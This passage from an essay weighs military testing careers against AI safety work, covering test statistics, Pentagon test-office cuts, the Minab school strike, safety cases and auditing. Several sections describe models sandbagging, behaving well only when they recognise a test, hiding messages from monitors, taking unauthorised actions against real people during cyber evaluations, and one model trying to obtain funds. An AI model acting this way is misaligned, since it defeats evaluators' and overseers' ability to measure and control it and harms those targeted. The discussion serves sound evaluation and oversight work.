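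Testers can't measure "appropriate" until someone turns it into a claim, such as "operators notice and stop a wrong engagement at least 99 times in 100", and works out how many trials would support it. Teams may not always do this. In October 2026, the GAO reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

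### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996.

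When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2,

which rounds up to 2,995 trials, all without a failure.

The numbers for the drone soon become unmanageable. The last row of the table shows the claim in its safety case, that the drone has less than a one in a thousand chance of killing anyone over a working life of 500 flights. That works out to less than 1 in 500,000 per flight.

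| Failure rate to rule out, per flight | Flights needed without a failure | Time at 20 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 500,000 | about 1.5 million | 205 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a good system can easily fail the test. If the drone's true failure rate were 1 in 2,000, half the 1 in 1,000 the testers want to show, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the requirement.

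One failure raises the number of flights needed for the 1-in-1,000 claim to about 4,740. If the team can blame the failure on the test (a badly set-up receiver, for example) and strike it from the record, it needs about 1,750 fewer flights. Sometimes the test is at fault, but because the team has a strong incentive to think so, someone outside it should decide which failures count and should write down the rules before the first flight.

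The best-known use of this calculation is *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study of self-driving cars by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It starts from the American rate of about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years. Companies with thousands of cars in service can cover such distances much faster, but the public is then taking part in the test.

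Testers can't use this method for a disaster that must never happen, because they couldn't run enough trials and the first failure would be the disaster itself. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as near misses, tests of individual safeguards, and arguments about the design. This is another reason to prefer the drone's small battery over software.

### When use differs from the test

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the testers fly the drone 100 times a day for 30 days, and its failures depend on the weather. They have 3,000 flights but only 30 samples of weather. If no flight fails, they can conclude only that fewer than about one day in ten is dangerous.

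Suppose next that 1% of flights in real use will meet jamming, and that jamming defeats both of the drone's channels half the time. The drone will escape on one flight in 200. If the testers never switch on a jammer, they could fly it for years and see nothing wrong. But an enemy who discovers that jamming works will use it on every flight, and the escape rate will rise to one in two. The average escape rate in ordinary conditions is a poor guide to the rate against someone looking for the worst case, which is why Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against an adversary who adapts.

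Updates cause a different problem, because a run of 2,995 clean flights is evidence about the version that flew. If an engineer changes one line in a small program, the team may be able to argue that the rest behaves as before and keep most of its evidence. That argument is much weaker for an AI model, because retraining can change its behaviour almost anywhere. Regression testing, which reruns old test cases after a change, will show whether known failures have come back, but not whether the new version has failures that the old cases don't cover. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each version, a developer who updates a model every two weeks would need more than 200 new trials a day.

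Monitoring can find failures that testing misses. If the drone escapes once in 20,000 flights, a test of 2,995 flights has only about a one-in-seven chance of revealing it. A fleet of 100 drones flying 500 times each would escape two or three times on average. But those escapes put people on the ground at risk, and monitors have to recognise a failure when it happens. They can easily tell when a drone has crossed a line on a map, but if a targeting system picks the wrong building and nobody checks afterwards, the strike will be logged as a success.

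### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Military testers deal with these problems as part of their job, and the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was one of the best places to learn how. On 27 May 2025, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts there. The office had 94 staff before the order, according to a defence official cited in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order allowed it 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

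Counts of the civilian staff before the cut vary. The official gave 82. The GAO's review counted 126 authorised posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of them were filled. The accessible version of GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, breaks the posts down by area, and its figures for May 2025 add up to 89. Depending on the count used, the order cut the total by between 63% and 76%.

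| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber staffing has nearly recovered, while land warfare has about a quarter of its former posts. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

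The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided it no longer needed to watch others. The remaining action officers, who assess individual programmes, told the GAO they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

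They also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of that route, but in February 2026 it was watching only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts.

Hegseth argued that the office was slowing the military down. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says that an internal review found redundant and non-essential functions, beyond what the law required, that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. Hegseth estimated that the reorganization would save $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A soldier can die waiting for a drone that is still in testing, and combat may reveal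 faults in cheap drones, which crews lose in large numbers, faster than a test range would.

The GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. Its warnings rest partly on statements from the action officers, who have an obvious interest in a larger office. Military Times noted that the GAO had identified a risk, not a confirmed case of troops receiving a weapon with an undetected fault.

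But Hegseth's argument is weakest for rare failures that kill the wrong people, because early use is least likely to reveal them. The department also hadn't backed up the argument with figures. DOT&E was required to report to Congress on how the cuts affected testing, but hadn't done so as of May 2026. According to the letter from Warren's office, the department had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the DOT&E website by 31 July. Those reports were one of the few ways outsiders could learn how real weapons perform in realistic tests.

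Meanwhile, there will be more autonomous systems to test. The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, by Bloomberg's count.

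US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps select targets. It reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, though many people shared the work.

The fullest account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's findings, these officials blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, and its headline overstates the findings, since AI is only one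 of the four causes listed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, believes a human made the final decision.

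Software can process old data as its makers intended and still recommend a school as a target, and a person with little time can approve it. A drone with an out-of-date map would fail in much the same way, with every component working. Human approval is a safeguard only if the person has the time and information to disagree. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

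An operational test could measure that safeguard. Testers could plant out-of-date entries in a realistic target list and have real analysts work through it at wartime speed. If the analysts caught all of 299 planted entries, the testers could be 95% confident that analysts miss fewer than 1 in 100. Even a miss rate of 1 in 100 might be too high. At that rate, if one entry in 100 were out of date, a force striking 1,000 targets a day would hit a wrong one about every ten days.

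Nobody outside the government knows whether anyone ran such a test on Maven, because the Pentagon hasn't published its findings on the Iran school strike. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. Members of Congress called for the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Newsweek found that the Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November. Without them, outsiders can't say how much Maven contributed to the strike, whether Claude had any part in it, or what the person who approved the target could see.

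The Pentagon began relying more on Maven before it had the answers. In March, the month after the strike, deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a formal, long-term programme, according to CSIS.

### What an engineer can learn from this work now

Someone who takes a job in military testing can still learn to plan a trial properly. That means turning a vague requirement into a measurable one, choosing users and conditions that resemble the real ones, deciding in advance what counts as a failure, and judging how much of the evidence still applies after the system is updated. They will also see how people use a machine when its designers aren't there, which is hard to learn from a benchmark.

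Newcomers to DOT&E will probably have fewer people to learn from. Its action officers are covering fields they don't know well, and the office has lost the senior deputies who gave it continuity from one director to the next. A newcomer might get a lot of responsibility early with very little correction. The services' own test agencies run more of the trials and may teach more, but Warren's letter mentions cuts there too.

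Test work won't teach anyone how to prove that a very rare disaster won't happen, because no team could run enough trials to show it. Testers also need to find out what happened to the systems they passed, and in military AI they may never hear. Civil aviation is far better at providing this feedback. Any engineer can look up how the design of the braking software contributed to the 1993 Warsaw crash and what Airbus changed afterwards.

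## Which skills carry over to AI safety work

A safety engineer who left a drone company for a frontier AI company would recognise much of the vocabulary, because AI developers now write safety cases, set risk thresholds and show their arguments to outside reviewers. But knowing the vocabulary doesn't mean the engineer could do the work or would get hired to do it.

### The case that AI safety needs system safety

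System safety researchers are the most confident that their methods apply. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by 96 experts. The experts admitted that AI developers often can't offer the numerical risk estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical industries. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, thinks much of this problem comes from confusing safety with the reliability of a model. Users, operators, managers and other software all affect whether a model does harm, so engineers have to design safety into the whole system. A hazard analysis also needs a stated use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have, and Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

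Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw similar lessons from past disasters. (AUC is a common score for a model's performance.) Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that nobody had explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. They also describe an American healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Less was spent on Black patients' care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were watching for bias. A test of how well it predicted costs wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

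Someone trained in STPA would probably ask what a number stands for, or what has changed since a part last worked. Researchers have begun to apply the method to the most capable models, as in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025).

However, Kroll and colleagues reject the debate about existential risk from future AI, which they see as drawing attention away from how real systems cause harm. Their work is therefore good evidence that hospitals and armies need system safety, but weaker evidence that system safety would help with an AI that deceives its developers, because they don't address that problem.

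### How an AI model differs from a drone

A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, so nobody can calculate its risk with a fault tree. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think much of their field carries over to AI, but even they expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly here (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers can still assess an AI agent the way they assess ordinary software under MIL-STD-882, by how much control it has. An agent that can change a bank's live systems on its own needs far more scrutiny than one whose suggestions a programmer must approve.

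Nobody can write a full specification for a general-purpose model. In aviation, engineers turn the obligations set by regulations and standards into requirements they can test. Feakins and colleagues count the lack of an equivalent for AI among the biggest challenges for AI safety cases. Engineers can still specify what a model must not be able to reach, such as "The agent can't write to the customer database." A requirement like "The model never helps anyone build a biological weapon" is much harder to test, because people have to decide what counts as help.

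A drone also doesn't know when it is on a test range. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to avoid triggering a safety threshold. A model might also behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves on 2% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The chance that it gets through 300 tests without a failure is

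(1 − 0.02 × 0.05)^300 = 0.999^300 ≈ 0.74.

A tester who knew only the 3/n rule would then report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1%. If the model couldn't recognise tests, its chance of passing them all would be about 0.2%. Running more tests of the same kind helps only a little, and not at all if the model recognises every one. It is better to set limits that hold whatever the model is trying to do, as the small battery did for the drone. One such limit is withholding a password so that the agent can't misuse it.

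Speed is another difference. Approvals at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex last one to three years, while Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when a condition no longer holds. This is essentially change control, but the engineer would have much less time for each decision.

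The last objection, that no process can replace research nobody has done, has no good reply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in 2024 that it wasn't yet possible to write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time. Such a case would depend on open questions, including whether people can supervise a model that is better at the task than they are. A safety engineer can point out that a step in the argument has no support, but quality assurance is poor preparation for inventing a training method that would support it.

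### Safety cases

The format of a safety case carries over almost unchanged. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and both AISI and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) use the Ministry of Defence's definition. Google DeepMind describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case argues that the model isn't capable of the harm, while a control case accepts that it may be capable and argues that safeguards will prevent the harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) breaks a broad claim of this sort into smaller ones that people can test. It assumes that the developer can notice a growing risk and deal with it within a month, which is a placeholder figure.

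*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a longer example about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case separates harm through the company's product code from harm by other routes, and records what each step of the argument depends on and what could undermine it. The decision-maker reads it at a project gate to decide whether to fund more work, so it sets out the controls and evidence that would later justify a claim that the agent is safe, without making that claim yet. An engineer who has taken a weapon through development would find this kind of meeting familiar.

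The content of AI safety cases needs more work. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice behind it. They say a typical case argues that a finished model is safe because tests found no serious problem. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step. They also found a published AI case that claims no risk from new cyberattacks and gives evidence, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. An experienced safety engineer should quickly notice the missing argument.

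Their example starts with a model that has learned about chemical and biological weapons from its training data. Developers can't remove all of that material, so they train the model on human feedback. This doesn't always work, so they add more training and safeguards. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as the model flattering users more.

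Some people in AI safety dislike the safety case format altogether. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Anthropic took a middle course in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and judged it very low but not negligible. They avoided the term "safety case" because they did not claim that the risk met a level fixed in advance. The work also had a practical effect, as it contributed to changes in how Anthropic trains its models that were meant to make their reasoning easier to monitor.

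### Evaluation design

Before military testers fire a missile, they work out where it could land if everything goes wrong. AI evaluators badly need the same habit, which for them means working out which computers an agent could reach before they test it. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute then changed its evaluation protocols.

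Testers from other industries also know how to turn a vague requirement into a measurable one, but they would need to learn a lot about models to interpret the results. If a model refuses to answer a question about weapons, the tester still doesn't know whether it could have answered. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have access to versions with few safeguards, and to be able to train the model further. Unlike drone testers, evaluators must also keep their test questions out of the training data, because otherwise the model may simply have learned the answers.

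AI tests also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's own report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to show much about how capable they are. Evaluators have to keep inventing harder tests, and a background in operational testing won't give them the ideas.

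### Auditing

Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to check AI developers' safety and security claims, using private information as well as public. They take much of the design from older industries. They insist on auditors who are independent of the company because Boeing had come to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two crashes killed 346 people. They also follow safety-critical engineering in examining the organisation as well as the technology, and in reading the developer's safety argument as well as the raw test results. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the international civil aviation rules on safety management.

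METR's (2026) review of part of an Anthropic risk report is an example of a good audit. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey about how people used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It judged the evidence inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported it.

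People who have reviewed hazard analyses will know that a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is weak. They would be less likely to make another of METR's criticisms, that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, because that takes knowledge of AI.

The demand for auditors looks real. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow fast, and propose an accreditation system with specialist endorsements. But they single out academic researchers for recruitment and don't mention weapons engineers. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, so a few years at a frontier AI company could delay a career in auditing it. Some of the work is still research, and they think the top two of their four levels of assurance aren't yet feasible.

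### Incident investigation

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for some traffic for 11 months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they were off from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026.

Traceability and verification exist to catch ordinary control failures like this one. A safety engineer would list every route by which people reach the model and require proof that the filter is running on each. The proof could be as simple as sending a harmless test phrase from every type of account each day and checking that it triggers the filter. This takes no knowledge of neural networks, and it is probably the best example of a skill that AI companies could use immediately.

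Aviation accident investigators would also know what to ask after an AI incident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and identified three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company hadn't fully answered questions about which models and dates the review covered, whether anyone had warned it beforehand, and how one model had tried to obtain funds. An accident investigator would ask the first two questions at the start of an investigation.

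Explaining why the model acted as it did is harder. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and investigators can read it much as they would listen to a cockpit recording, but it may not accurately describe what drove the decision. Airbus could lower a weight threshold after the Warsaw crash, but investigators will rarely find a single number to change in a language model.

### Security

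The evidence of demand is strongest for security skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence from spring 2026, cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI lab jobs on 80,000 Hours' board required information security skills. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* advises experienced security staff to start applying now, because they can learn about AI much more easily than AI specialists can learn security. The AI knowledge they need is mostly conceptual, whereas learning to think like an attacker takes long practice. This argument is plausible, but 80,000 Hours gives no figures for how long either group takes to learn the other's field.

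Security also covers cases where part of the system is trying to defeat the safeguards, which system safety handles badly. Researchers in AI control look for ways to prevent a model from causing harm even if it has bad aims. They treat the model much like a dishonest employee, except that it may have access to more systems than any single person, act before people can intervene, and hide messages in innocent-looking text.

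80,000 Hours' advice doesn't extend to safety engineers in general. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety and security cases have historically been separate fields. So Lockheed Martin's AI red team job is a much better match than its system safety job in Manassas. That advantage may not last, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* leaves open how much security work will remain for humans, given what Anthropic's Mythos model can do.

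### Release decisions

Releasing a model is like accepting a weapon's remaining risk, because in both cases someone with authority has to make the decision. Feakins and colleagues also compare AI companies' capability thresholds with the safety integrity levels that other industries use to set how much protection a hazard needs. Integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, though, while AI companies have set their thresholds under voluntary commitments.

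The scoring doesn't work for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues note that if an accident could end humanity, its severity looks infinite, and so does the risk, however small the probability. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an organisation stop when further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the loss is infinite, no safety measure is disproportionate, and the company could never release anything. Somebody still has to choose a tolerable probability of catastrophe, and they can't work it out from experience with drones.

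An engineer from a regulated industry would also have to get used to the pace and the lack of outside checks. The blogger thezvi (2026) observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and that a month now seems like quite a while. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the report but hadn't.

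### When AI agents write the code

Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Language models are starting to do safety paperwork too. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes a system for medical devices and cites studies of models that help with hazard analysis or look for gaps in safety arguments. An engineer whose main skill is filling in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) tables will face growing competition from software.

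Knowing whether the data is right should become more valuable. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accept bad designs without noticing. Organisations expected that they would need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. This favours people with industry experience but makes that experience harder to get, because beginners used to learn judgement by doing the dull work.

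Safety engineers also know about common-cause failure, which matters more when one model does several jobs. Suppose an AI agent puts a serious fault into one code change in 100, and an independent reviewer misses one fault in ten. Then one change in 1,000 will go through with a serious fault. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and misses half the faults, the rate rises to one in 200. Like the drone's two identical channels, the second copy adds much less safety than it appears to.

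### What hiring managers look for

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026, excluding frontier AI companies. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. This seems like a good reason to spend a few years in industry.

But employers want particular kinds of experience. MATS Research found that the most persuasive evidence for a candidate was direct experience of working with them, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. A manager on a sonar programme usually can't provide such a recommendation. The missing skills MATS lists include research taste (a sense of which problems are worth pursuing), navigating large codebases and, for policy jobs, experience of government, but not hazard analysis or quality assurance. *Talent Constraints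 in AI Safety* lists shortages in research, policy, generalists, grantmaking and leadership, but not in system safety. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers asked for people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. They would accept a track record from either jobs or projects.

Industry experience matters most at frontier AI companies. MATS Research found that the engineers who build safety measures into these companies' products need senior software skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. However, the companies mostly fill those posts from their existing staff.

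The surveys can't show whether AI safety organisations don't need system safety or need it without realising. Feakins and colleagues would probably say they need it, and the biological weapons filters give that view some support. Either way, a job applicant still has to persuade an employer who isn't looking for their skills.

Thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as technology, law and operations, told interviewers that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had made. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Employers were struggling too, and one had received 670 applications for a single post. Most of the people who described their own career changes came forward after an earlier article on the subject, so the interviews may underrepresent those who moved easily. The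 interviews also provide little information about safety engineers in particular.

### Other ways to learn the same things

An engineer who wants these skills has several alternatives to a weapons maker.

| Route | What it teaches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Hazard analysis, certification, learning from public accident reports | Slow projects and little contact with frontier AI |
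| Medical devices | Risk management, clinical evidence, following up complaints after sale | Accidents usually harm one patient at a time |
| Government institutes such as AISI | Testing frontier models, research on safety cases | Lower pay than at AI companies, and some posts have citizenship or clearance rules |
| Independent evaluators such as METR | Designing evaluations, reviewing developers' arguments | Few openings for beginners |
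| Fellowships such as MATS | AI safety research, with a mentor who can vouch for the fellow | Very low acceptance rates |

People can learn hazard analysis and quality assurance in civil aviation or the medical device industry, so the claim that no cleaner route exists is wrong for these skills. A civil employer can still teach bad habits, as Boeing's example shows. In medical devices, the Therac-25 radiation machine killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Kroll and colleagues blame overconfidence in its design and poor risk assessment, which led people to ignore or discount the incidents.

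Someone who can already program would get closer to what employers want by working directly with AI models. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), the training programmes that the 38 surveyed leaders of AI safety organisations recommended most were BlueDot's courses, the Talos Fellowship and MATS, in that order.

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Someone with a 3% chance at each of five programmes would have about a 14% chance of at least one place if the decisions were independent, though strong applicants will do better. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but newer graduates face more competition, with 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish such fellowships in 2026. An engineer with a family to support may reasonably prefer a steady job at an aircraft company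 while they apply.

Defence experience is more clearly useful for protecting AI models from foreign spies or checking that countries comply with an agreement on AI chips. 80,000 Hours lists national security experience and hardware security among the most valuable skills for this work, and says the ability to get a security clearance keeps important options open. But an engineer could get much of the same experience at a government cyber-defence agency without helping to build a weapon.

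## How an employer's purpose can change around an engineer

Mission drift is a change in what an organisation's work is for, compared with what staff expected when they joined. Someone who weighed the harm and good of a job before accepting it may discover two years later that the work serves a different purpose. An engineer can test a system well and still have no say in who uses it.

A company's purpose changes most easily when its product is general-purpose. A company with a language model can enter another business just by finding a new customer, whereas a sonar maker would first have to design a new product. An engineer who trained the model to summarise long contracts has also trained it to summarise intelligence reports, and the company can sell it for that use without the engineer's permission.

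Other kinds of drift start with a decision by management. Managers can rewrite the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the product, or sign a contract that lets the buyer decide. They can drop a pledge because competitors are winning the business it rules out. They can also reassign a team. For example, people who measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests have the skills to make it refuse less often for a military customer.

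### Google, from Project Maven to classified work

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. (The Maven Smart System, which US forces were using when they hit the school in Minab, grew out of it.) Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google then published a set of AI principles, in which it promised to build no AI for weapons and none for surveillance that breaks international norms.

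The pledge never ruled out all military work, so anyone who joined because they took the principles as a promise to stay out of defence had misread them from the start. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that Google was supplying cloud services to armed forces, including the US military, in 2024. That May, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, or 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts.

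In February 2025 Google removed the explicit pledge from its website. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), the new version cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on national security. Google still promised human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights. But these commitments are mostly about how Google will build whatever it chooses to, whereas the old principles named things it wouldn't build. Turner recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, insisted the principles "haven't changed", even though the two versions clearly differ.

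The weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. One company's history can't establish a rate, but if a reversal like this had a one-in-seven chance each year, an engineer who stayed three years would have a 37% chance of seeing one.

In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the armed forces. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The prototypes had uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and they became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. The companies' announcements in 2025 had given few details.

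Google took the largest step in April 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. It did so by amending an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). An employee who had accepted the original deal would have had to reconsider.

### What Google agreed to

The full contract is classified, so outsiders know its terms only from press reports. It permits use for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* described a deal with no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but this early account relied second-hand on a single anonymous source. Later reports, including Nolan's, quoted some limiting language from the contract, which describes Google's AI as something that is "not intended for", and "should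 not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that people don't properly oversee.

Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty the other side can enforce, while "should not" sounds more like advice. Google also has no veto over how the government uses its models, according to a source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) notes that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, reads this to mean that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

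Much then depends on what "lawful" covers. Legal experts say that American agencies can already buy people's data from commercial brokers and have AI piece it together, which in practice would amount to mass surveillance. The main limits on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. Congress was far from passing limits of its own in April, according to Axios. So an engineer's work could be put to more uses without any change to Google's contract.

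On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives their purpose as "lawful operational use". The department said it wanted to avoid depending on any one AI supplier. That is sensible purchasing, but it also means a company that withdraws, as Google did in 2018, will cause the Pentagon much less trouble.

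### What a supplier can see on a classified network

When an ordinary customer uses Gemini, the request goes to Google's computers. Google can filter it, log it, and close the account if the customer breaks the rules. Classified work can run on equipment with no connection to outside networks, and the records stay there unless the customer shares them. Google Cloud announced in May 2025 that it was authorised to run such equipment at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's level for secret data, and that customers could use Gemini there and at the Top Secret tier. A few employees with security clearances may see some of the classified work, but most of the people who trained the model won't.

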